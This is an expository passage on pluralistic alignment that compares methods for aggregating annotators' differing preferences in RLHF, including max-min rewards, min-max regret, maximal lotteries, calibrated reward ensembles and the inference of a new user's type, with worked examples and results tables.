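The worst-off group's reward model is often the least accurate, because small groups supply little data. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2026) criticise *MaxMin-RLHF* on this point in *SharedRep-RLHF*. When they replicated it on film reviews, the minority did roughly as well as the majority only once the minority's share reached about 20 percent.

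They keep the max-min objective but learn low-rank rewards, in which the groups share features and differ only in how they weight them. The model can then learn what conciseness looks like from the majority's data, for example, though it still needs the minority's data to learn how much that group values conciseness.

In the film-review test, the simulated majority wanted concise text, and the minority wanted text that was mainly positive but also concise. In a second test, on school maths problems, both groups valued correct answers, but the majority mostly wanted brevity and the minority mostly wanted step-by-step explanations. The table gives the minority's average score.

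| Minority's share | Reviews, separate rewards | Reviews, shared features | Maths, separate rewards | Maths, shared features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | not reported | not reported | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |

Sharing features helped most when the minority was small. On the maths problems, it did slightly worse than the older method once the minority reached 15 percent. The headline gain of up to 20 points in win rate comes from the maths test with a 5 percent minority. The older method did worse in that test than with a 1 percent minority, so an unlucky training run may explain part of the gap.

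Mukherjee and colleagues state an error bound for each group that shrinks as the whole dataset grows, however little of the data comes from that group. This can't hold in general, because a group's weights can't be learned without any of its judgements. Park and colleagues' bound for a similar model is more plausible, because one part shrinks with everyone's data and another only with the person's own. Mukherjee and colleagues also give the algorithm each annotator's group in their experiments, so they don't test the method on hidden types.

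### Regret against each type's best model

Chidambaram and colleagues protect the worst-off type differently. They define a type's *regret* as the average reward it would get from its own best model minus the average reward it gets from the shared one. They then look for the shared model that minimises the largest regret, again with a KL penalty.

Adding a constant to a type's rewards raises both averages equally, so regret doesn't change. Min-max regret therefore avoids the problem with zero points. The theorem doesn't apply to it, because the theorem covers only rules that combine the types' rewards for one answer at a time, and regret also uses the rewards of other answers, through each type's best model. Shirali and colleagues note that the Borda count falls outside the theorem for the same reason.

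The drawback is also similar, because irrelevant alternatives can now affect the result. In the running example, if a developer has to pick a single answer, answers 1 and 2 tie, each with a largest regret of 1.10. If answer 5, the very short one, which type A scores 9 and type B scores 1, is added back, type A's regret for answer 2 doubles to 2.20. Answer 1 then beats answer 2, although nobody's opinion of either has changed.

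Comparing regret across types still requires scores in comparable units. If type A's scores were (9, 1, 1), the rule without a KL penalty would give the short answer two thirds of the time instead of half. Types that choose more consistently get more protection, whether or not they have more at stake.

The exact optimisation takes a lot of computation, so Chidambaram and colleagues approximate it. They train one model by DPO with a weight on each annotator, measure every type's regret, raise the weights of the types with high regret, and repeat. The table shows the largest regret of any type in their tests on simulated poll respondents and simulated personalities.

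| Method | Opinion polls | Personalities |
|---|---|---|
| Min-max regret | 1.73 | 3.44 |
| Ordinary DPO | 3.18 | 4.14 |
| Equal mix of the types' models | 3.54 | 6.26 |

The method cut the largest regret by 46 percent on the polls but only 17 percent on the personalities, compared with ordinary DPO. The theory assumes that EM-DPO has found the types correctly, but these regrets are calculated for the groups it inferred, and it inferred one too many in the personality data.

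### Voting rules

Voting rules use only how often people prefer one answer to another, so they avoid comparing one person's rewards with another's. Developers can choose a rule by accident. Halpern and colleagues point out that many developers reduce several annotators' labels to a majority vote before fitting a reward model. This replaces the Borda count with the *Copeland rule*, which ranks each answer by how many others it beats in a majority vote.

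A *maximal lottery* is a random choice among answers that no other random choice beats on average. For the three types whose majority preferences form a cycle, it picks each answer a third of the time. *Nash learning from human feedback* applies the same idea to language models by training a model to do as well as possible against its strongest opponent.

However, maximal lotteries do little for minorities. If three quarters of the population in the running example are type A, a majority prefers answer 1 to each of the others, so the lottery always picks it. Type B never gets the thorough answer, whereas the average-reward model in the first table still gives it 28.6 percent of the time.

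The case for maximal lotteries is strongest when the types are unknown. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, prove that estimates of the average reward from anonymous comparisons can be arbitrarily far off, even with two BTL types and two answers. The loss in average reward can still be limited if everyone's rewards lie between 0 and 1. Let η measure how sharply people's choices respond to reward gaps. According to Halpern and colleagues, when η is large, the best achievable average reward can be up to about η/2 times what a maximal lottery gets, and no rule that sees one comparison per annotator has a better worst case. For standard reward learning without a KL penalty, the worst-case factor is at least about η. A developer who has recovered the types can calculate the average reward directly and doesn't need the maximal lottery's guarantee.

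Language models often produce many versions of the same answer, which is another problem for rules based on the Borda count. Ten paraphrases of the very thorough answer would count as ten opponents and could change how answers 1 and 2 rank. Procaccia and colleagues weight each answer by the share of the space of possible answers that lies closest to it, so near-copies split one weight. Maximal lotteries are immune to exact copies but not to near-copies.

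### Sets of rewards that match the population

A developer can also keep the disagreement instead of resolving it. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* trains its reward models one at a time to match the annotators' votes. The first model fits the share of annotators who preferred each answer. Each later model fits the remaining error, and the procedure then adjusts the models' weights.

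On four datasets, two to four reward models were enough to match the vote shares better than any single model that picks one answer outright in each comparison. Such a model is easy to beat, because if 63 percent of annotators prefer an answer, its squared error is at least 0.37², or 0.14. An ordinary BTL model could predict 63 percent and have no error. The set is useful because each model in it represents one definite set of preferences.

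The developer can show users one answer from each member, combine the answers into a consensus statement, pick the member closest to a user's stated preference, or draw a member at random. Drawing at random keeps variety across many requests but does little for any one person. In the running example, a type A user would get the short answer 40 percent of the time.

A set that matches the population might include some extreme members, but the paper proves that removing them does limited harm to the match. A reward function is an outlier if its rate of disagreement with a random annotator is more than m times the best possible function's rate plus a small margin. Outliers make up at most 1/(m − 1) of the set's weight.

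The theorem gives only a weak guarantee for divided populations. In MultiPref, the majority side gets 63 percent of the votes on average, so even the best function disagrees with annotators at least 37 percent of the time. Since no function can disagree more than 100 percent of the time, m has to be below 2.7. The theorem then allows outliers to make up 59 percent of the weight. In a more united population, the outliers may be the people a pluralistic model should represent. If 5 percent of people disagree with everyone else on every pair, their reward function disagrees with a random annotator 95 percent of the time, and filtering outliers with m = 10 would remove it.

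### Inferring a new user's type

Personalising avoids most of these compromises, but the system has to work out which type a new user belongs to. It can infer this from a few of the user's choices with Bayes' rule, as EM-DPO does for annotators.

If a new user in the running example picks answer 1 over answer 2, the probability of type A rises from 1/2 to

(1/2 × 3/4) / (1/2 × 3/4 + 1/2 × 1/4) = 3/4.

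If the user then picks answer 1 over answer 3, the probability that they are type A rises from 3/4 to 9/11. Instead of committing to one type, the system can weight the two types' rewards by their probabilities. After the first choice the weights are 3/4 and 1/4, which produces the same model as averaging over a population that is three quarters type A. This model gives the user the short answer 49.6 percent of the time.

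Suppose the system keeps asking for similar choices between short and thorough answers to different prompts. Each choice multiplies or divides the odds by 3, so a lead of three choices for one side gives odds of 27 to 1. If the system stops at that lead, it asks 5.6 questions on average and identifies the right type 96 percent of the time.

Personalisation takes longer for members of small types. If only 5 percent of users are type A, a user who chooses the short answer once has just a 14 percent probability of being type A. That probability rises above half only once the user has chosen the short answer three more times than the long one. These probabilities are correct, but they mean that everyone starts out with a model close to the majority's.

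Some users fit no type well. Rather than assign each new user to a type, Park and colleagues learn the user's weights on features learned from earlier users' data. They also analyse clustering, where using more clusters makes each one match its members better but leaves less data to fit it. More individualised methods may not be worth the trouble yet, because Kirk and colleagues' participants gained little from models tuned to their own ratings.

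### When everyone should get the same answer

A recovered type describes what people choose, which is sometimes bad to provide. If one type consistently prefers false but reassuring medical answers, a model personalised to that type would learn to give them. Shirali and colleagues accept that a single policy may be better where a shared standard of truth or safety matters more than individual preference.

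Often the developer can separate the two. Type A users might get a short answer about a medicine and type B users a thorough one, as long as both answers give the same dose. The case for common rules is clearer when a request could harm other people, because we can't infer their preferences from the user's type. Somebody has to decide where these limits lie, because they can't be learned from comparisons, which record a preference for brevity and a preference for flattery in the same way.

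Personalising is harder in politics because matching each user's views could narrow the information they see and reinforce their existing beliefs, as Halpern and colleagues warn. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* treats this risk as a reason to keep the set of reward models small. It suggests that a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer on highly contested issues, but acknowledges that apparently neutral answers can contain hidden biases.

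### Errors carried over from recovery

These policies can protect only the types the developer has found. Suppose type A is 95 percent of the population, type B is 5 percent, and the recovery method merges them. The merged type prefers answer 1 to answer 2 with probability 72.5 percent, close to type A's 75. Averaging, max-min and min-max regret then all return the same model, because there is only one type. Type B's true regret is about 0.42, but regret calculated from the recovered types would be zero.

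Small types, which worst-off rules are meant to protect, are the most likely to vanish like this because they take the most data to learn.

False types do more damage under these rules than under averaging. Suppose noise produces a third type with scores (1, 1, 3) and an estimated weight of 2 percent. It hardly affects the average, but min-max regret protects it as much as the real types. This raises answer 3's probability from 22 to 33 percent, although nobody in the population likes answer 3 best.

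### Annotators and the public

The recovered mixing weights describe the annotators, who may differ from the people who use the model. If three quarters of annotators but only half of users are type A, averaging with the annotators' weights favours the short answer for no good reason. These weights would also be the wrong starting point for inferring a new user's type.

Recovered types make this fairly easy to correct, which is a real advantage over a pooled reward model. Once the profiles are known, one anonymous comparison from each member of a representative sample is enough to estimate the public's weights. If a share s of the sample prefers answer 1 to answer 2, type A's weight q satisfies

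s = q × 3/4 + (1 − q) × 1/4, so q = 2s − 1/2.

A share of 60 percent means that 70 percent of the public is type A. With 1,000 people, the standard error of the 70 percent estimate is about 3 percentage points.

This works only if the public consists of the same types as the annotators. A group that contributed no annotators has no profile to reweight, and its members' choices in the survey would only shift the estimated shares of the types already found.
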